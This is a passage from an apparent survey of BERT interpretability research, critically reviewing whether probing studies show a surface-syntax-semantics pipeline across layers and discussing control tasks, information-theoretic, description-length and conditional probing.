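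Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, gave a description of BERT similar to the pipeline claim, with surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They trained single-layer probes on BERT-base for ten tasks from a collection called SentEval. Unlike the edge probing tasks, these concern the whole sentence, so the probe received only the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. They also probed a copy of BERT with random weights, because even an untrained network preserves a good deal of information about its input.

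| Level | Task | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Lead over untrained BERT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 |
| Surface | Which words occur | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic | Disturbed word order | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 |
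| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 |
| Semantic | Swapped clauses | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 |
| Semantic | A replaced noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 |

The two surface tasks clearly peak in lower layers than the rest. The difference between syntax and semantics is much harder to find in these figures. Niu and colleagues observe that all the syntactic tasks and all but one of the semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. The comparison with the untrained model also complicates the surface result. At layer 12, the probe for sentence length scores 69.5% on the trained BERT, 21.4 points below its score on the untrained one. Sentence length therefore peaks in the lower layers partly because training has made it harder to extract from the upper ones.

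Jawahar and colleagues ran two further experiments on syntax, with rather different results. In one, they sorted the vectors of short phrases into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The match was best at layer 1, at 0.38, and fell to 0.19 by layer 12, which places phrase types at the bottom of the model rather than in the middle.

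Jawahar and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from the vector at the verb's position, with the verb itself masked. When no misleading noun stood between subject and verb, the score was 90.9 at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7 at layer 8. With four such nouns, it rose from 20 at layer 1 to 48.9 at layer 9. They conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance links. The task is the same in both cases, so its linguistic level can't explain why the harder sentences gain so much more from the deeper layers.

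In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) looked for stages in BERT models fine-tuned for question answering. They projected each layer's token vectors onto two dimensions and described four phases. In one example, the question is what Emily is afraid of, and the text includes the statements that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats. In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic. In the middle layers, "Emily" moves close to "wolf". In higher layers, the question's tokens move close to the sentence about wolves and cats, and in the last layers "cats" separates from all the other tokens.

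Van Aken and colleagues supported this with probes on single layers. Scores for entity types peaked first, scores for coreference and relations later, and scores for recognizing the relevant sentences last. The additional training barely changed the scores for entities, coreference and relations, except in the last layers, where some of that information disappeared. The study has no probes for tagging or parsing, so it covers only the later part of the pipeline. The phases also overlap, and the researchers note that BERT can run several at once. For GPT-2, they inspected only the projections. These partly resembled BERT's, but the last layer did not separate the answer from the rest of its sentence.

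De Vries and colleagues tested whether the order is specific to English. They probed BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and mBERT, which covers 104 languages, on Dutch data for tagging, dependency parsing, entity recognition and coreference. Both models showed roughly the order known from English. The mixing weights peaked in earlier layers in mBERT than in BERTje on every task. The weights declined towards the top layers in both models. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to turn general features back into particular word pieces, because BERT's output is mostly a copy of its input.

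De Vries and colleagues then examined tagging by word class. For 85% of the test words, the probes on every layer of both models gave the right tag. Results for the remaining 1,720 words varied by class. Scores for closed classes, such as conjunctions, rose for about six layers and then mostly stayed level. Scores for verbs improved over more layers than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. With BERTje, the probes mistook the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-language) for a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 and tagged it correctly before and after. A single average for tagging hides these differences, and they concluded that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems".

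The general idea has still lasted. Niu and colleagues described it in 2022 as widely accepted. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) tests a version of it on BERT, using part-of-speech tagging as the syntactic task and sentiment analysis and question answering as the semantic ones.

### Three readings of "pipeline"

To call BERT's layers a pipeline can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

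The most modest interpretation is that, averaged over many examples, a probe can extract parts of speech from lower layers than coreference. Probes measure this kind of extractability, and the results for English and Dutch models are broadly consistent, at least for the earliest and latest tasks in the order.

Probe scores alone don't establish the stronger claim that BERT computes parts of speech in its lower layers and coreference in its higher ones. A lower layer might compute a property in a form the probe can't extract, and a later layer might only make it easier to extract. The probe may also combine cues into an answer that BERT never computes.

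On the strongest reading of the pipeline claim, BERT's later stages depend on its earlier ones. In a classical system, the parser takes the tagger's output as its input. If BERT worked this way, its layers for coreference would use the parts of speech and parses from lower layers. Those would have to be computed first, because a layer can only use what is already in the vectors it receives. But finding the stages in this order does not show that one depends on another. Coreference might take more layers than tagging because the words involved are further apart, without using the tags at all. To test for dependence, a researcher would have to damage the part-of-speech information in a lower layer and check whether coreference gets worse.

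Tenney and colleagues assert outright that linguistic information becomes readable in a particular order across BERT's layers. They also describe the layers in terms of computation. The published abstract mentions "regions responsible for each step", and in the other version they set out to explore "the computation performed at each layer". Their probes can't confirm these claims about computation. They do not claim that coreference in BERT relies on earlier tagging or parsing, although a reader could easily infer that from the title. They do emphasize a dependence in the opposite direction, from semantic roles back to the type of an entity.

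They are more cautious in discussing the limitations than in their title. They write that failing to find a pattern with the probe does not guarantee that the model lacks it, and that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They recommend combining probes with studies of the model's behavior. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reaffirmed the experimental findings on BERT-base but disputed that they show a pipeline of computations.

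## Whether the order comes from the tasks or from the test data

In BERT-large, the expected layer is 5.69 for dependencies and 9.47 for coreference. We can conclude from these numbers that a task's linguistic level determines its layer only if the scores really differ, the tasks belong to different levels of the pipeline, and the two sets of test examples do not differ in anything else that affects depth.

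The last premise is the weak one, because each task has its own examples, and the distance between the relevant words varies from task to task. Results from studies with different test data have also conflicted. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of BERT research, notes that two studies located short phrases in BERT's lower layers, while another located both phrases and parts of speech in the middle layers. Each of the three studies used a different set of tasks.

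### Context length as a mediator

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the premise for one property of the examples. They define the context length of a prediction as the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make it. In practice, they measure the distance between the first and last token of the labeled spans. If the earlier span runs from token $i_1$ to $j_1$ and the later one from $i_2$ to $j_2$, the context length is $j_2 - i_1$. With only one span, it is $j_1 - i_1$. In "Thank you very much, Tony", a coreference example from Fayyaz and colleagues, "you" and "Tony" refer to the same person, and the context length is 4 if the comma counts as a token. For the entity "the special Olympics", it is 2.

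Slobodkin and colleagues treat context length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The kind of task influences the distance between the spans, which in turn influences the expected layer. The task may also affect the layer directly, and linguistic level can explain the expected layer only if this direct effect exists.

They repeated the probing on BERT-base with the original eight tasks except part-of-speech tagging, which labels single words. In one experiment, they computed the expected layer only from examples up to a maximum length and raised that maximum one token at a time. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose with the maximum, so these tasks appear to be handled in later layers when the test set includes longer examples.

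They sorted the test examples into ranges three tokens wide (0–2, 3–5 and so on), with a last range for everything longer, and computed an expected layer for each range. Three tokens was the narrowest width that kept at least 1% of the examples in every range. To save computation, they sorted only the test examples and trained each probe on all lengths together. A probe trained on few long examples may do badly on them even if BERT represents them well, so the scores for rare lengths are the least reliable.

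### An invented reversal

Differences in span length between test sets can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose task X has an expected layer of 3 on short spans and 6 on long ones, while task Y has 4 and 7. If the test set for X is 90% long spans and the test set for Y is 90% short spans, the average is 5.7 for X and 4.3 for Y. X then appears to come later than Y, although it comes earlier on both short and long spans.

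| Task | Short spans | Long spans | Share of long spans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | 90% | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 10% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 |

X has a lower expected layer than Y at each length but a higher one overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Anyone who saw only the overall averages would conclude that the model processes Y first.

The natural direct effect removes the distortion by giving both tasks the same mix of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, with the mix taken from $t_1$:

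$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big[E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1)\big] \cdot P(c \mid t_1)$$

$E(c, t)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ on examples in length range $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of $t_1$'s examples in that range. With X as $t_1$ and Y as $t_2$, the result is 0.1 × (4 − 3) + 0.9 × (7 − 6) = 1. Y is one layer later than X once the lengths match, although its raw average is 1.4 layers earlier.

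The averages in the example are approximate. An expected layer is a ratio with the total gain as its denominator, so a range where the probe gains little from BERT's layers should count for less than its share of the examples. If both probes gained 10 points on short spans and 40 on long ones, and the score were accuracy, the overall expected layers would be about 5.9 for X and 4.9 for Y. The reversal would remain, but the difference would shrink from 1.4 layers to 1.0. Accounting for gain in this way is still inexact for F1, the score Tenney and colleagues used. The formula for the natural direct effect also weights each range only by its share of examples.

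### How far the order of the real tasks can move

The critique's main real example compares dependency parsing with entity recognition. Dependencies have the lower expected layer at every range of context lengths, but they would have the higher one if all the dependency examples had context lengths of 9 or more tokens and all the entity examples had lengths of 3 to 5. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the order of semantic roles and constituents can reverse in the same way. Roles have the higher expected layer at every length, but would have the lower one if all the role examples had lengths of 0 to 2 and all the constituent examples had lengths of 9 or more.

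Both cases show that an uncontrolled comparison can mislead, but neither contradicts the pipeline order. Parsing comes before entities and semantic roles in the textbook order, and also in the results within each range. On BERT-base, controlling for length corrects the one pair of pipeline tasks that was out of order in the original BERT-large scores.

For each pair of tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues also compared the raw difference in expected layers with the natural direct effect, using each task's own mix of lengths in turn. In one comparison, the difference shrank by 86%, from about 0.85 of a layer to 0.12. In another, it became more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. The ratio is that high because the raw difference was close to zero. For some pairs, the order of the tasks also changed.

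Their most quoted result is that the seven tasks can appear in 196 different orders. They calculated the lowest and highest expected layer that each task could have under any mix of lengths, and counted an order as possible if values within those ranges could produce it. Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the measurements rule out about 96% of them. The one order that the researchers write out is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles, where entities are the only pipeline task out of place.

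The count of 196 possible orders allows each task its own extreme mix of examples, such as only long dependencies for one task and only short entities for another, and no ordinary corpus looks like that. The limits are also the highest and lowest of several estimates, some based on as little as 1% of a test set, so random error widens them and increases the number of possible orders. The count is therefore better evidence that the ranking depends on the data than of how much the ranking would vary between realistic datasets.

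Context length as measured here also misses some of the context that a task requires. In the sentence about "toronto" in the playoffs, the entity is a single word, so its context length is about zero, but BERT has to use later words to recognize it as a team. Two tasks with equal span distances may still differ in how much of the sentence they require, which could explain part of the remaining difference in depth.

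A defender of the pipeline claim could accept all this, since Slobodkin and colleagues dispute only the interpretation of the original findings. Coreference tends to link distant expressions, so a probe may well need more layers for it on ordinary text. But if distance explains the order, a task's linguistic level is a poor guide to how many layers a particular example needs. A pronoun next to its antecedent might need fewer layers than a verb whose subject is twenty words away.

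Kunz and Kuhlmann reduced the differences in data by using two tasks of the same form on the same sentences. One probe predicts the position of a word's parent in the dependency tree, and the other predicts the position of its grandparent. In "a very large house", the parent of "very" is "large" and the grandparent is "house". They expected grandparents to come in later layers than parents. Measured by the best single layer for each task, grandparents came later in three of their seven BERT models, tied with parents in three, and came earlier in the Swedish model. On average, the first three layers supplied 67% of the total gain for parents and 61% for grandparents, but the Hebrew model reversed this order, with 27% for parents and 51% for grandparents. Even with matched sentences, the order is only a tendency. The two tasks also still differ in distance, because a word's grandparent is often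 further away than its parent.

The same task can also appear at different depths in similar models, so the kind of task alone does not fix the layer. Fayyaz and colleagues compared three 12-layer models on the same five tasks, using the compression score of a separate probe for each layer. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper ones in ELECTRA, a relative of BERT trained to detect replaced tokens in a text. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training tasks cause this difference, because BERT and XLNet have to recover input tokens at the last layer and so may lose some contextual information in their last layers that ELECTRA still needs. The order of tasks within each model can stay the same despite such a shift, but the layer number found for a task applies only to the model in which it was measured.

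### How closely the scores follow the pipeline

Niu and colleagues left the examples as they were and tested how well the published scores fit the claimed order. For the ten sentence tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair. One ranking is the linguistic level of each task (surface 1, syntactic 2, semantic 3), and the other is its best layer. The version that allows for ties is:

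$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

$C$ is the number of task pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Of the $n_0$ pairs, $n_1$ are tied on level and $n_2$ on layer. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and the published best layers give $(24 - 3)/\sqrt{31 \times 40}$, or 0.596.

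That moderate figure comes mainly from the two surface tasks, sentence length and which words occur. Both peak at lower layers than every other task, which accounts for 16 of the 24 pairs in the expected order. Without these two tasks, $\tau$ drops to 0.269. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, 8 are in the expected order, 3 are reversed and 4 are tied. When Niu and colleagues gave every task a different layer, 8 pairs were in the expected order and 7 were reversed, for a $\tau$ of 0.049. These scores provide almost no support for a boundary between syntax and semantics.

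However, the result depends on how the tasks are labeled. The collection classifies subject number, object number and tense as semantic, but Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer in a footnote that these are arguably syntactic or morphological. If those three tasks move to the syntactic group, the same formula gives about 0.60 for syntax against semantics, instead of 0.269. That leaves only two semantic tasks, detecting swapped clauses and detecting a replaced noun or verb, so the higher figure is no more reliable than the lower one. Ten tasks are too few to settle the question when relabeling three changes the coefficient this much.

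For the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues, Niu and colleagues mostly used Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They correlated each task's position in the pipeline with several scores:

| Score for each task | Correlation with pipeline position ($r$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains (KL divergence from uniform) | −0.869 | 0.005 |
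| Decline of the gains with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The $p$ value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. For the last row, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by their gain on each task and compared this ranking with the order of the layers. They estimated the ranks from published histograms because Tenney and colleagues did not print the individual gains. The coefficient is highest for part-of-speech tagging (0.659), where the gains shrink most steadily with depth, and lowest for relations (0.261).

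The expected layers fit the claimed order very well, but so does the concentration of the gains. This suggests that BERT might instead add surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. Evenly spread gains pull a task's expected layer towards the middle of the model (12.5 in BERT-large), so semantic tasks would have higher expected layers even if BERT had no later semantic stage. In support of this, Niu and colleagues point out that the gains peak in the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight. They call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive" and consider the data equally consistent with both accounts.

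Spread alone does not explain the centre of gravity of 15.80 for coreference, though, because it should pull the value towards 12. The coreference probe puts more weight on the upper half of the model, as the pipeline claim predicts. The weak correlation of 0.319 for centres of gravity also depends on placing proto-roles seventh and relations eighth, although neither task has a fixed place in the pipeline. For the other six tasks, the published averages give an $r$ of about 0.87, but most of that correlation comes from part-of-speech tagging at the low end and coreference at the high end.

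Pearson's $r$ also treats positions in the pipeline as evenly spaced, much as an expected layer treats layer numbers. Niu and colleagues call treating layer numbers this way a fallacy, and the same objection applies to their own test. Kendall's $\tau$ doesn't assume even spacing and is still 0.79 for the expected layers, since only 3 of the 28 pairs of tasks are out of order. The expected layers therefore do follow the pipeline order closely for these eight tasks. But eight tasks are too few to separate the effect of linguistic level from the effects of other properties that vary with it, such as difficulty, distance and spread.

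### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also built a new probe, GridLoc, partly because mixing weights are the same for every sentence. GridLoc assigns weights to token positions and layers separately for each sentence. In every layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network processes the token vectors $h_t^{(\ell)}$ and assigns each position a weight $a_t^{(\ell)}$. The probe adds up the weighted vectors to get one vector per layer. It then gives each layer a weight $b^{(\ell)}$ and adds up those vectors too:

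$$\hat h^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad \tilde h = \sum_\ell b^{(\ell)} \hat h^{(\ell)}$$

Both sets of weights sum to 1. An MLP predicts the label from $\tilde h$, and training adjusts the weighting networks and the MLP together while BERT stays frozen.

The researchers applied GridLoc to BERT-base on the same ten sentence tasks. They trained it with 20 random seeds for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the top layer after every epoch, which gave 600 data points per task. The correlation with linguistic level was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. This agrees with their analysis of the older scores, in which only the surface tasks differed from the rest.

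The top layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation across sentences was about one layer or more on eight of the ten tasks, and it was 2.4 layers for tense. This spread also depended on the seed. For detecting disturbed word order, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a cluster of sentences at layer 12.

The token positions were much more consistent. For most sentences, GridLoc put the most weight on the same token in every layer, and usually on one that made linguistic sense. This was the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. The exception was parse tree depth, where the token with the most weight changed with the layer. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues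 don't know how this pattern relates to tree depth. They take it as evidence against the pipeline claim, because word classes belong to a single level of the pipeline but appear here at different depths. The pattern fits what de Vries and colleagues found in Dutch, where word classes also differed.

The 600 data points are weaker evidence than 600 independent measurements would be, because they come from the same ten tasks with the same disputed labels, and the 30 from each run come from one probe as it trains. In one run that Niu and colleagues plot, the layer weights did not settle until about epoch 15. Including the earlier epochs adds noise, which tends to lower correlations, so the correlation of 0.134 may understate the order in fully trained probes.

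GridLoc's results also depend on using attention weights as a measure of importance. Niu and colleagues argue that attention has generally proven to be a good indicator and cite, among others, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which is more critical than the citation suggests. Serrano and Smith zeroed selected attention weights in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than zeroing a random one, but in most cases it didn't change the class. They then zeroed weights one by one until the class changed. In ten of the 16 models that processed words in context, for over half the texts, this took fewer steps when they ordered the weights using gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight) than when they ordered them by size. They conclude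 that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that randomly rearranging a model's attention weights often changes its output very little. Neither study tested attention over the layers of BERT, but GridLoc is also a text classifier with attention on top, so the same doubts apply. If several layers contain the same information, the probe can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions, which could explain some of the differences between seeds. The doubts do not apply to the weak relation between syntax and semantics in the scores of Jawahar and colleagues, because those scores come from accuracies, not from a probe's attention weights.

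### Sorting sentences without a list of tasks

All these tests start from tasks that linguists defined in advance, so they can only find what those tasks measure. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, instead looked for the properties that vary most in BERT's vectors. They ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT-base and collected vectors for two tokens per sentence, the special token at the start and the main predicate, usually a verb. For the predicate, they used layers 3, 6 and 11. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors differ most. For each of the first five components, they examined the sentences with the highest and lowest values to find what those had in common.

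If BERT's layers followed the pipeline, the components should have moved from word forms and grammar towards sentence meaning from the lower to the upper layers. At layer 3, they mostly separated sentences by particular verbs, such as "have", "know" and "said" with quotation marks. Layer 6 added a grammatical category, the imperative. At layer 11, the first component correlated with sentence length (0.57), and its low end held technical instructions such as recipes. Other components at that layer separated out short exclamations, incomplete phrases and sentences with "there is". The vectors for the special token also varied mostly with length, rare words and type of utterance. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that the upper layers mainly track a mixture of low-level features, presumably because these help with BERT's two training tasks.

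The result counts against the idea that abstract meaning dominates the upper layers, but it is compatible with the probing scores. The first principal components capture what makes the vectors vary most, and a probe can extract a property that contributes very little to that variation. The first three components account for only 8% of the variance in the predicate vectors at layer 3 and 36% at layer 11. Information about coreference could lie in the remaining variance, or in the vectors for pronouns and names, which the study did not examine. The researchers also say they judged the groups of sentences by eye and looked only at extreme values, so they may have missed patterns in the middle of the range.

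## Present, easy to read out, and used: what a probe result shows

If a study matched all its tasks for context length, as Slobodkin and colleagues recommend, and still found parts of speech in lower layers than coreference, it would show where a probe can extract the two properties. It would not show whether BERT's layers compute them in that order or use them at all, because a probe is a separate model trained afterwards. GridLoc, the probe of Niu and colleagues, has the same limitation, since its layer weights describe the probe.

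### Four claims about one layer

A statement such as "layer 5 encodes syntax" can mean any of four things.

| Claim about a property at a layer | Exact meaning |
|---|---|
| Present | Some function of the layer's output vectors, however complicated, predicts the property better than the overall frequencies of its labels do |
| Easy to read out | A probe of a stated type, such as a linear classifier, predicts it accurately after training on a stated amount of data |
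| Computed there | The layer's own additions to the residual stream derive the property from other information in the layer's input |
| Used | If the property had a different value in the stream and everything else stayed the same, later layers would produce a different output |

The residual stream makes it easy for a property to meet the first two conditions without the last two. As an invented example, take a direction $d$ of length 1 in a decoder's stream. Layer 3 adds $2d$ at every noun and $-2d$ at every verb, and no other layer adds anything along $d$. The stream that enters layer 20 then satisfies

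$$d \cdot h_{20} = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k<20} d \cdot (a_k + m_k) = \pm 2$$

with $d \cdot h_0 = 0$. A linear probe can separate nouns from verbs perfectly at layer 20, although the model did the work 17 layers earlier. If no later attention head or neuron responds to $d$, and the unembedding ignores it too, the model would also make the same predictions with the signs reversed. In BERT, the normalization after each addition rescales the number, but a probe could usually still tell the two classes apart.

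Attention can also make a property readable at a new position by copying it from another position, without computing it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) identified the layers in which BERT transfers grammatical number from a noun to its verb. A probe on the verb could improve at those layers even though they only move the information.

### Control tasks

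A high score may also owe more to the probe than to the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept in every sentence. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

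$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They tested several probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. The table gives percentages for the lower recurrent layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
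| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags, but it is far better at memorizing random ones. An MLP scored 92.3% on finding a word's parent in the dependency tree, and 93.0% on a control task in which each word always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last. Edge probing also uses an MLP, so its high scores alone don't show that the performance comes mostly from BERT rather than from the probe.

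Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and the word is a strong clue to its tag. If the same is true of BERT, the early peak for part-of-speech tagging partly reflects how well the lower layers preserve word identity.

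The method assumes that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task. *Probing via Prompting* questions this, because a probe that prompts the model reached 74.48% on random tags, although the study's other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The vectors contain the word's identity, so the control score depends on them as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. A selective probe may also rely on another cue that correlates with the label, such as a neighbouring word, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

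A control rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes beat these controls in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) by 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

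### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor with access to $R$. A real probe leaves at least that much uncertainty, so its score gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should choose the most accurate probe, whatever its size.

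The same definition leads to a result that seems to make probing pointless. BERT is deterministic, so its vectors can't contain more information about a property than the sentence $S$ does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, a function exists that recovers the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

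The two outer terms are equal, so the middle ones must equal them too. BERT's output contains exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text.

The argument also applies to the vectors of any single layer, if they also differ for every sentence. A single token's embedding at layer 0 contains nothing about its neighbours, but once attention has mixed in the rest of the sentence, someone with unlimited resources could recover the whole sentence from that token's vector. The presence of information can therefore distinguish layer 0 from the layers above it, but it can't put those layers in order. If "BERT represents syntax at layer 6" means only that the information is present, the same is true of nearly every layer.

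Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For dependency labels, BERT provided more information than fastText in every language, with a gain of 12% in English and less elsewhere. For part-of-speech tagging, it provided more in only five of eleven languages, and the gain in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In the other six languages, the estimated gain for tagging was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. The researchers attribute this to limited training data, so even their estimates depend on how easily a probe can learn the task.

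Their control replaces the representation, while Hewitt and Liang's replaces the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent if the control is random.

The usual reply is that probing was never meant to measure mutual information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, a network may make a property easier to extract without adding information about it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and recommend that future research define ease of extraction more rigorously.

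One such definition, $V$-information, limits the predictor to a chosen family of functions $V$:

$$H_V(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_V(R \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T \mid R)$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can reach. If $V$ contains every function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If $V$ contains only linear classifiers, a layer can increase the information by rearranging its input. This makes "easy to read out" precise, but only relative to $V$. A property may be easy for an MLP to read out and hard for a linear probe, and the definition doesn't determine which of them resembles how BERT's later layers read the stream.

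### Description length

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* also measures how much effort the probe needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags, each takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. If both already had the same trained probe, a tag it gave a probability of 7/8 would take only 0.19 bits. But Bob has no probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to send him one.

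The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, with a discount for weights that don't need to be precise. The online code avoids sending them. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags at full price, and both train the same probe on those. She uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the tags come from $K$ classes and $B_1, \dots, B_S$ are the successive blocks, the length is

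$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $|B_1|$ is the number of tags in the first block, and $q_j(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ assigns to $y_i$, the correct tag for the word with vector $x_i$. If the vectors have a clear structure, the probe learns the rule from a few examples, and most of the blocks need only short codes.

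On ELMo's word embeddings, an MLP probe was more accurate on random control tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked the two more sensibly, as the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The gap was wider at the first recurrent layer, where the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Ranking the layers by description length gave the same order across five random seeds, while ranking them by accuracy did not.

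A second comparison used a copy of ELMo with its trained embeddings but random weights above them. In an edge probing test, tagging accuracy was 91.3% from the embeddings, 95.7% from the random first layer and 97.8% from the trained one. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from mixing in neighbouring words with random weights. A higher score at the next layer may mean only that the probe has access to more context.

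Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and for most tasks they do. But for coreference at ELMo's second layer, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code is clearly shorter (55 against 65). The codes also disagree, by small margins, on which recurrent layer is better for entities and relations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which online codes gave much tighter estimates, and repeats its own measurements on ten reshufflings of the data. Description length is a better measure of ease of extraction than accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses the information. In the invented example, the tag along $d$ would have a very short code at layer 20 whether or not the model used it.

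### Conditional probing

Most studies compare a layer with a baseline, such as the word embeddings, by subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. This can give the wrong result when the two contain different information about a property. Suppose a probe on the embeddings tags 90 of 100 words correctly, and a probe on a higher layer tags the other 10 correctly but only 63 of the 90. The subtraction gives 73 − 90 = −17, although the probe on the higher layer correctly tags every word that the probe on the embeddings gets wrong.

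Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe the baseline $B$ together with the layer's vectors $\phi(X)$, and subtract the score of a probe that receives $B$ and a row of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

In the example, a probe that combines the two sources perfectly scores 100, and the result is +10.

On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 12 layers, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part not available from the embeddings persists into much later layers, and that only the information the embeddings already supply fades. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the results for entities or sentiment. In ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second on parts of speech shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

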